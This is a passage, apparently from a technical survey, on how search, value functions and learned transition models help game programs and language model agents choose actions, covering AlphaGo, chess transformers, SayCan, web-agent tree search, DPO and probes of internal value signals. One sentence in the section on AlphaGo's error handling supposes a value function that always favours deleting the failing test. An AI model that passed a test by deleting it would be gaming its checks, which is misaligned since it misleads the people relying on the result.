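| Version | Elo | Full AlphaGo's wins against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-move network, no search | 1517 | 100% |
| Search with rollouts only | 1457 | 100% |
| Search with the value network only | 1655 | 100% |
| Search with the value network and rollouts | 2077 | 100% |
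| Search with the human-move and value networks | 2177 | 99% |
| Search with the human-move network and rollouts | 2416 | 95% |
| Full AlphaGo | 2890 | |

Removing the human-move network from the full program lowered its rating by 813 points, more than removing the value network (474) or the rollouts (713). Without the human-move network, the search relied on simple patterns to suggest moves. The value network and the rollouts both evaluate positions, so each partly compensates when the other is removed, and the 474-point drop probably understates the importance of having some estimate of value.

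The version rated 2416 is evidence against the claim that an agent needs reinforcement learning. Its human-move network and rollout policy had both learned only to predict human moves. It took its transition model from the rules of Go and calculated values by averaging the results of finished games. It beat the human-move network alone in 96% of games. Search can therefore turn predictions of human behaviour into much better choices, if it can simulate what follows and recognise a win.

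### Why the search used human moves

The RL network was the stronger player, but AlphaGo did better when its search took candidate moves from the network trained to predict human moves. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. They don't report a win rate for this comparison or test the explanation directly.

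The failing-test example makes this explanation plausible. If training gives one action a probability of 0.99, four samples will all be that action 96% of the time. The value function then has no alternatives to compare, so it can't correct the policy when that action is wrong. A policy that spreads probability more evenly makes worse choices by itself but gives the value function more actions to compare.

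For evaluating positions, however, a value network based on the RL network's games worked better than one based on the human-move network's games. This makes sense because a position's value depends on how well the players continue, and the full program plays much more like a strong player than an average one.

A better policy can also make search worse if it is slow. One larger version of the human-move network averaged its predictions over eight rotated and reflected copies of the board. It won 69% of games against the standard version when both chose moves directly. When used inside the search, it won only 5% of games, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5, so the program could examine far fewer positions.

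The distributed version of AlphaGo, which ran on many machines, beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none in October 2015. Fan won two of five informal games with less time per move.

### Moves, state values and action values in chess

AlphaGo's networks learned from different data, which makes it hard to compare learning moves with learning values. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues made this comparison in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took positions from 10 million online games and used Stockfish 16, a strong chess engine that searches ahead, to estimate the probability of winning for each position and each legal move. They then trained transformers on this data in three ways.

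One chess network learned to predict Stockfish's best move and played the move to which it gave the highest probability. A second learned state values. It evaluated the position after each legal move and played the move that led to the worst position for the opponent, which requires a one-step transition model. The third learned action values and played the move with the highest value. None of them searched further ahead.

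| What the network learned | Chess puzzles solved | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |
| State values | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Action values | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |

These networks had 9 million parameters and, for the puzzle results, were trained on the same games. One position provides about 30 action values but only one state value, so the action-value network had far more training examples. When Ruoss and colleagues gave each network 40 million examples, the action-value and state-value networks did about equally well, and both stayed more than 250 points ahead of the network that copied moves.

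Choosing by value may be only part of the reason for that lead. A label that names only the best move leaves out how good the others are, whereas a value distinguishes a slight mistake from a serious one. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training the move network on the engine's full preferences over moves would close most of the gap, but they didn't test this. The move network copied an engine's best moves rather than human moves, so it had better examples than a language model learning from ordinary text.

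They also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against themselves. Each has a network that produces both move probabilities and values, so the same trained system can choose moves using either.

| Program | Most probable move | Best value after one move | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

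Choosing moves by value instead of probability added 215 Elo points in AlphaZero and 126 in Leela. Search added more than 400 in each. Choosing by value was slower than choosing the most probable move because the program had to evaluate the position after every legal move. AlphaZero took an average of 127 milliseconds per choice by value, 4.5 by probability and 293 with search.

### Search stored in a value function

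The largest action-value network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of the puzzles without searching, while AlphaZero solved 95.6% with 400 simulations per move. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It also scored 2299 in the internal tournament, well below the 2711 of Stockfish, which supplied its training values.

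Much of what a search finds can therefore be built into a value function in advance, but the computation still has to be done. Stockfish's evaluations for the training data would have taken 8,864 days on one processor. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the aim of this work as distilling a search algorithm, not building the strongest possible player. *Stop Regressing* (2024) shows that the training loss matters too. In the same setup, spreading each target value over neighbouring value ranges, instead of assigning it to one, closed the gap with AlphaZero's 400-simulation search on puzzles.

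Always choosing the move with the highest value caused a failure in won positions. The training values from Stockfish were 100% for every forced win, whether it took three moves or thirty. The network could therefore start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move and never finish the game. The corridor example has the same problem when the discount factor is 1. A lower factor would favour the faster win.

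Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by calling Stockfish when the five best moves all appeared to be winning. The network's playing results therefore include some help from Stockfish's search, though only in positions where the network was already far ahead. The network's input also left out the history of the game, so the program checked separately whether a move would cause a draw by repetition.

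### A language model and a robot's skills

A language model can propose actions while a separate value function checks whether they will work. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built such a system, SayCan, for a robot in an office kitchen. The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. SayCan scores each skill as

P(skill's description | instruction and earlier steps) × P(skill succeeds | current state)

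The language model PaLM supplies the first probability. The second comes from a value function, which estimates a skill's probability of success because the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product of the two probabilities, adds it to the list of earlier steps and repeats the process until the system selects "done".

Suppose someone has spilled a drink. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the value function might give these actions success probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for the sponge first.

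Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions, and human raters judged whether each plan would achieve the instruction. For comparison, one version had no value function and chose the skill with the highest language model probability. Another version let the language model write a plan freely, then matched each step to the most similar skill.

| Instructions | SayCan | Without the value function | Free text matched to skills |
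|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 | 84% | 67% | 74% |
| 11 that depend on the robot's current state | 64% | 18% | 36% |
| 15 that need many steps | 73% | 67% | 60% |

The largest difference was on instructions that depend on the current state, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot may already be holding it. There were only 11 of these, so the percentages represent seven, two and four correct plans. The value function made little difference on long tasks, where most failures occurred because the language model selected "done" too early. Replacing PaLM with a weaker language model while keeping the same value functions lowered the overall planning success rate from 84% to 70%.

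The robot carried out 74% of the instructions in a mock kitchen and 60% in a real one. A policy that received the whole instruction, with no language model to divide it into steps, succeeded at none. The value functions came from reinforcement learning, but Ahn and colleagues found that policies trained by imitation controlled the robot better. The value function therefore didn't always describe the policy that moved the robot, but it still helped distinguish feasible skills from impossible ones.

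SayCan's value function estimates whether the next skill will succeed, not whether the whole task will. For the failing test, an equivalent system would multiply the probability of each command by the probability that it runs without an error. Both commands run, so the system would keep choosing the immediate edit. Multiplying by the true Q wouldn't change that choice, since 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 is more than 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.116. The system would always edit and succeed 30% of the time, less often than the base model does by sampling. Multiplication makes sense when the language model's probability measures whether an action is suitable, but works badly when it measures only how often people take that action.

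### Search on websites

A chess or Go program can work out exactly what each move does from the rules of the game. A website doesn't come with such rules, but a program can sometimes use the site itself as the transition model. Koh, McAleer and colleagues did this in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024). A language model proposes several actions, the program tries them, and a model that can read images scores each resulting page by how likely the task is to succeed from there. The program continues from the page with the best score. To return to an earlier page, it resets the site and repeats the actions that led there.

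With GPT-4o as the underlying model, search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites that require looking at images, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the related WebArena tasks. These scores reflect a model from 2024, but the gains show what search added to the same policy. The value function was also a prompted model, with no critic trained on the tasks, so a system doesn't need further reinforcement learning to compare outcomes before it acts.

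This kind of search on websites takes many more actions than the final solution contains, and it works only because the test sites can be reset to their starting state. On a real shopping site, trying an action may result in a purchase.

### Errors in the value estimate

A value function that is accurate on average can still lead to bad choices, because picking the action with the highest estimate favours actions the function overestimates. Comparing more candidates makes this worse. Suppose that in the failing-test example, the base model proposes a useless command 1% of the time, an immediate edit 79% and reading the log 20%. The useless command never makes the test pass, but the value function gives it 0.95. The function's other estimates are correct, and the system uses it only for the first choice.

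| Candidates compared | Probability of choosing the useless command | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 35% |
| 4 | 4% | 45% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 63% | 21% |

Sampling a few candidates helps because they usually include the log and rarely include the useless command. With 100 candidates, the system does worse than it would without the value function. If it scored every available action, it would always choose the useless command. Sampling from the policy therefore gives some protection, as long as the policy rarely proposes the actions that the value function gets wrong.

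Real value functions do make such errors. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that a PPO critic was close to chance at picking the best of five next steps, so ranking candidates with it would gain little. In SayCan, 35% of the errors came from the value estimates and the rest from the language model. Expert players who reviewed the chess network's losses to other programs found that, in most of them, a single tactical blunder could explain the loss. The network's estimates were also less reliable in unfamiliar positions. The 9-million-parameter version was rated 2054 against other programs in ordinary chess but 1539 in a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

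AlphaGo reduces the effect of errors in its value estimates in two ways. It averages the value network's estimates with the results of rollouts, whose errors differ from the network's. It also plays the most visited move instead of the one with the highest value, because a single extreme evaluation can raise a move's average without giving it many visits. Neither method removes a recurring error, such as a value function that always assigns a high value to deleting the failing test.

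### Actions that can't be undone

A system that searches by acting needs to be able to undo its actions. Version control makes this possible for a failed edit, but a sent email cannot be undone.

Ranking proposed actions by Q avoids this problem, since the system can score an action without taking it. But Q must be accurate for actions whose results the system may never have seen. Searching with a learned transition model also lets the system evaluate actions without taking them, but small errors accumulate over a long prediction, as they do over a long run. Searching fewer steps ahead and using a value function to estimate what follows limits this error.

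*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes an attempt to provide a transition model for software and other environments in which language models act. It argues that research has concentrated on the policy and that these environments still lack a general-purpose model. The language world model predicts the next state in text. Developers can use it as a simulator separate from the agent, or train one model both to predict states and to choose actions. The combined version would bring language models closer to Sutton's common model of an agent, in which the transition model is a distinct component.

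*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that a transition model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. For the failing test, predicting whether an edit will make it pass is enough, and the exact wording of the error message usually doesn't matter. The paper also notes that people use the term "world model" for simulators, video generators and predictors of actions, and that even a policy can count as containing one.

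### A transition model inside the policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a transition model, even if nobody trained it to predict anything. The agent in their theorem is a policy that receives a goal as part of its input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

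Under these conditions, the agent's choices are enough to estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.14 when n is 11, 0.06 when n is 51 and 0.03 when n is 201. An agent needs a more accurate model as it handles longer goals or fails less often. However, even a competent agent may know very little about rare events. For P = 0.01 and n = 51, the error can be 0.02, twice the probability.

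The proof relies on giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observing which one it pursues. Suppose an experimenter could reset the code after every edit and ask the agent to edit the named line ten times, making the test pass either at most k times or more than k times. An agent that knows the edit works 90% of the time will aim for more than k passes when k is low, and for at most k when k is at its highest values. The experimenter can estimate the probability the agent is acting on from the value of k at which its choice changes. Richens and colleagues use a series of such choices to recover the transition model without looking inside the network.

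A second theorem covers agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities, so it doesn't need to have learned them. An agent needs a model when its goals take several steps, as in the failing test.

The first theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, that the agent sees the full state, and that every state is reachable from every other. The last condition rules out irreversible actions, whose results a system would most need to predict before acting. A coding agent also sees only part of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion doesn't depend on seeing the full state.

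Some of the theorem's conditions can be relaxed in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the condition on the failure rate. Richens and colleagues could still recover a transition model with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

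The result challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 view that the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal one. But the theorem concerns what can be inferred from the policy's choices, and Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't show how the agent uses this information. An agent that looked up the right action for every state and goal in a huge table would satisfy the theorem without predicting or comparing anything. A general policy may therefore contain the information needed for search and still select actions without searching.

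## Value estimates already inside a language model

A policy can contain information about values as well as about transitions, so a value function does not have to be a separate network like AlphaGo's value network or PPO's critic. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty changes a model's probabilities by amounts that depend on the values of its actions. Someone who knows the probabilities before and after training can sometimes infer those values.

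### Values from changes in probability

At the optimum of KL-penalised training, each new probability is the old one times an exponential of the action's value. In a task with several steps, that value is Q:

π(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

Dividing by π₀, taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

β log(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) = β log Z(s) = β log Σₐ π₀(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

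An action's advantage is therefore β times the change in its log-probability. Q and V here are "soft" versions of the usual value functions. Q counts future rewards minus future KL penalties, and V is a log-average over actions that gives extra weight to the better ones.

For the failing test, with β = 0.1 and behaviour after reading the log held fixed, the calculation goes as follows.

| First action | Probability before training | Probability after training | β × change in log-probability |
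|---|---|---|---|
| Edit at once | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.14 |
| Read the log | 0.20 | 0.80 | +0.14 |

The difference between the two results is 0.28, which matches the gap between the actions' success rates, 0.58 and 0.30. The soft V at the start is 0.441, which is the trained model's success rate of 0.525 minus a penalty of 0.084.

If training also improves the second choice, reading the log is worth 0.85 after the penalty. The model then reads it first 98% of the time, and the same calculation gives a gap of 0.55. The probability of the first action therefore reflects how well the model does later.

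The calculation recovers the differences between the actions' success rates but not the rates themselves. If the success rates were 0.68 and 0.40, the trained probabilities would be the same. A system needs the actual rates to decide whether a task is worth attempting.

The result is also wrong if training stops early or the comparison uses the wrong reference model. If training had stopped when the probability of reading the log was 0.50, the calculated gap would be 0.14. Comparing the fully trained model with a reference that gave both actions a probability of 0.5 would produce the same wrong figure. DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference model every 400 steps, so comparing the trained model with the original base model would not recover R1-Zero's values.

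### Token values from preferences between answers

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, applied this relationship to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, without a separate reward model or critic. Its original derivation treated a whole answer as one action. Rafailov and colleagues derived it again with tokens as actions:

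1. Each token determines the next state, so its advantage is r + V(next state) − V(current state). This equals β times the change in the token's log-probability.
2. Adding these up over an answer cancels the values in between and leaves the total reward minus V(prompt).
3. Two answers to the same prompt share V(prompt), so subtracting one sum from the other leaves the difference between their rewards.

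DPO adjusts the model until these differences fit people's preferences. The model thereby learns an advantage for every token, even though people judged only whole answers.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrated this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The change in log-probability identified the tokens that were now wrong and stayed about the same for the others. The demonstration of credit assignment is promising but relies on inspecting examples.

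They also showed that, for an optimally trained model, searching for the most probable continuation is equivalent to searching with the reward and the value function. In a test on 256 posts, they used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. With five beams, GPT-4 judged the model's summaries better than the human-preferred ones 10 to 15% more often than without search. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the results got worse, which suggests that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

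Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) later tested the log-probability formula in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, with less favourable results. They had models write four candidates for each paragraph of a mathematical solution, and a program kept the candidate whose log-probability increased most from the base model to the trained one. Averaged over three models, this solved 63.5% of the problems, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random. The result is evidence against treating the formula as a reliable critic for existing models, though it doesn't show which assumption failed.

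Rafailov and colleagues argue more broadly that a language model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, are always an optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This is a weak claim, because the reward can be whatever makes the model's existing behaviour optimal. In the failing-test example, with β = 1 and a reference that gives both actions equal probability, the base model's implied Q-value is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher for the immediate edit than for reading the log. The actual success rate is 0.28 higher for reading the log.

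*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related proof that the logits of a model trained only to predict the next token are the optimal Q-function for a certain problem of inferring rewards from behaviour. The proof assumes that near-optimal experts wrote the training text, but the programmers in the failing-test example are not near-optimal experts.

### Look-ahead in next-token prediction

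*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result from the chain rule of probability. An energy-based model gives each complete text a score, R, and makes the text's probability proportional to exp(R). The KL-penalised optimum is a model of this kind. The review *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes the same connection for single actions, where the energy is −Q.

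Blondel and colleagues prove that every energy-based model of text has an exactly matching next-token model. If r(s, y) is the part of the score that belongs to token y after text s, the next-token model's logit has to be

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s, y)

where V(s, y) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(q) over all tokens that could follow y. It is 0 if y ends the text. The logit therefore includes a soft value for everything that could come later.

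For example, suppose only three complete texts are possible and all have the same score. One begins with "edit" and two begin with "read". The energy-based model gives each text a probability of one third, so the next-token model must give "read" a probability of two thirds before it has written either continuation. The logit for "read" is log 2, or about 0.69, higher than the logit for "edit" because twice as many texts begin with "read".

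Next-token training and direct training of the energy-based model also have the same best solution, provided that each model can represent any function. Blondel and colleagues confirmed this with language models small enough that a computer could add up the scores of all possible texts. They use the result to answer Bachmann and Nagarajan, who had argued that next-token training is short-sighted and leads to failures in planning. Blondel and colleagues argue that the objective allows look-ahead, but its optimum is difficult to reach.

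Calculating the next-token logits exactly from an energy-based model takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the text. A trained network has to approximate this calculation from the preceding tokens alone, which may be hard. Blondel and colleagues also prove that the resulting error, measured by KL divergence, is at most 2T times the largest logit error, where T is the maximum text length. With logit errors of up to 0.01 and texts of up to 1,000 tokens, this limit is 20, which still allows very different distributions.

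The look-ahead also predicts likely texts rather than successful actions, so a perfect predictor of the programmers' transcripts would still give an immediate edit a probability of 0.8.

### Unpredictable responses

Rafailov et al. and Blondel et al. assume that the state is only text and that adding a token determines the next state. This assumption fails in a tool loop when the environment's response is uncertain, as it is after an immediate edit.

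At the optimum, the change in log-probability still gives the correct gap between actions, but adding up the changes no longer gives the reward of a run. After an immediate edit, the sum is −0.14 whether or not the test passes. The return minus V(start) is 0.56 if it passes and −0.44 if it fails. Weighted by their probabilities, these average −0.14, and any difference from that average is luck. Training with DPO on preferences between such runs would therefore reinforce the decision to edit when the edit was merely lucky. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO could train agents that browse the web, but their derivation doesn't cover websites with unpredictable responses.

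The energy-based model has a more serious problem if it scores whole transcripts, including the test results, because it then treats those results as if they were actions it could choose. With β = 0.1, it would give almost all its probability to transcripts that end in a pass, so the matching next-token model would read the log with probability 0.33, the same as when conditioned on success. The KL-penalised optimum is 0.80, or 0.98 if training also improves the later choice.

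Blondel and colleagues also give a soft version of the Bellman equation that avoids this error. It takes an ordinary average over the environment's responses and uses the log-average only for the model's own choices. The exact match they show between the two kinds of model applies to the special case in which the environment can respond in only one way.

### Temporal-difference signals in Llama

Values calculated from a language model's probabilities don't show that the network itself computes values, because a fixed habit can produce the same probabilities. To tell the two apart, researchers study the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

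*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) looks for TD errors in the activations of Llama 3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model. In the main task, the model first chose left or right, which earned nothing but led to one of two states. It then chose again and received a reward. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the record in its prompt. It played 100 separate games of 30 rounds each, with random actions in the first seven rounds.

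The model earned much more than random choices would and often found the best sequence of choices, while a version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance. Q-learning, which counts future rewards, fitted the larger model's choices better than a version that counted only immediate rewards (negative log-likelihoods of 2,729 and 2,864, where lower is better). A model that only repeated earlier actions scored 5,745, worse than chance.

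Demircan and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that express activations as combinations of a few features. One feature, in the 34th of the language model's 80 blocks, correlated at 0.58 with the TD errors of the fitted Q-learning model. When they set this feature to zero before each choice, the language model earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Setting it to −10 weakened the signals for values and TD errors in later blocks.

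In a second task, the model predicted the moves of Q-learning agents on a five-by-five grid. Removing four TD features significantly reduced its accuracy, while removing features with the lowest correlations had little effect.

In the third task, which had no rewards, the model predicted the next step of a random walk through a network of connected points. Its features correlated more strongly with the TD errors of a system learning which points it would visit later (0.60) than with surprise at the next point (0.18). Removing the best-matching feature lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. According to Demircan and colleagues, the model had trained only on next-token prediction. This result suggests that such signals may have appeared in it because they can help with prediction as well as with earning rewards.

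These experiments give causal evidence that the features contribute to choices in small tasks. The match with TD learning is partial, since a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation. The control features may also have had little to do with the tasks. Demircan and colleagues studied only one model in this detail and had to train new autoencoders for each task, so the results don't show that Llama has a general value function.

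### Internal predictions of success

A probe is a small model that learns to predict something from a network's activations. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on activations recorded after a model had read a question but before it wrote anything. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes predicted whether the answer would be correct. Probes trained on trivia also worked on other kinds of factual questions, and they predicted correctness better than the models' own stated confidence did.

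Long reasoning can make success harder to predict in advance. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) measured predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. For the model GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort, a linear probe reached 0.64 and a nonlinear one 0.76 at predicting whether the majority of five answers would be right. But the nonlinear probe lost more accuracy than the linear one when predicting the exact success rate. Success may be harder to predict in these cases because it depends on reasoning the model hasn't done yet.

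Such a prediction can replace PPO's separate critic. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes POISE, which estimates the expected reward for a prompt using a small probe on the policy's activations. POISE then uses this estimate to calculate the advantage of each answer. The method still requires extra components, but they are much smaller than a second language model.

Xu and colleagues looked for more specific signals by training a probe with TD learning to predict success, then removing its least important inputs. Less than 1% of the activations in a layer, which they call "value neurons", predicted success about as well as the full set. Before the model began its answer, value neurons predicted success with an average AUC of 0.67 over four models and two sets of problems. Question length alone reached 0.62 and predicted success better than the value neurons for one model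 on both sets, so the signal may partly reflect how hard the problem looks.

### Decoding a value and changing a choice

A successful probe shows that activations contain information about success, but not that the model uses this information when it chooses. Xu and colleagues tested this by setting the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The unmodified model solved 75.2% of a set of test problems. The table gives the average for four layers, changed one at a time.

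| Activations set to zero | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random choice | 74.6% |
| Most useful to a next-token probe | 76.4% |
| Largest weights | 71.6% |
| Chosen by Wanda, a method for pruning networks | 65.8% |

In one of these layers, the same change lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8%. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another. The value neurons therefore seem particularly important for reasoning. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because some of these activations may simply be unusually large. Damage to reasoning also doesn't show that the model compares values. In the failing-test example, a more direct experiment would be to raise the model's internal estimate of success after reading the log, without changing its other activations, and measure whether it reads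 the log more often.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports an experiment on models' beliefs about hidden facts in games. The researchers used probes to find directions in the activations that represented these beliefs, then shifted the activations along those directions. This affected the models' actions only weakly, and even shifts towards the truth didn't reliably change their strategy. The experiment shows that a model can represent something relevant to a decision and make little use of it, although these representations were beliefs about the state of a game, not estimates of value.

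*Represented but Not Used* (2026) examines the same gap for values in language model agents and calls it "Value-Policy Dissociation". It argues that earlier work mostly added value estimates for training or search and rarely studied how an unmodified agent uses the estimates it already has. Schmied and colleagues had found a similar gap between what models write and what they do. Gemma 2 usually worked out in writing which button to press but then often pressed another.

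A separate program can act on an estimate even if the model doesn't. Xu and colleagues trained a second probe on the models' activations to predict the TD error of each paragraph in a solution, or how much the paragraph changed the chance of a correct answer. They then repeated the search with four candidates per paragraph, and this time the program kept the one with the highest predicted TD error. The models solved 72.3% of the problems on average, compared with 66.1% for random choice and 67.3% when the program used each model's own judgement of which candidate was correct.
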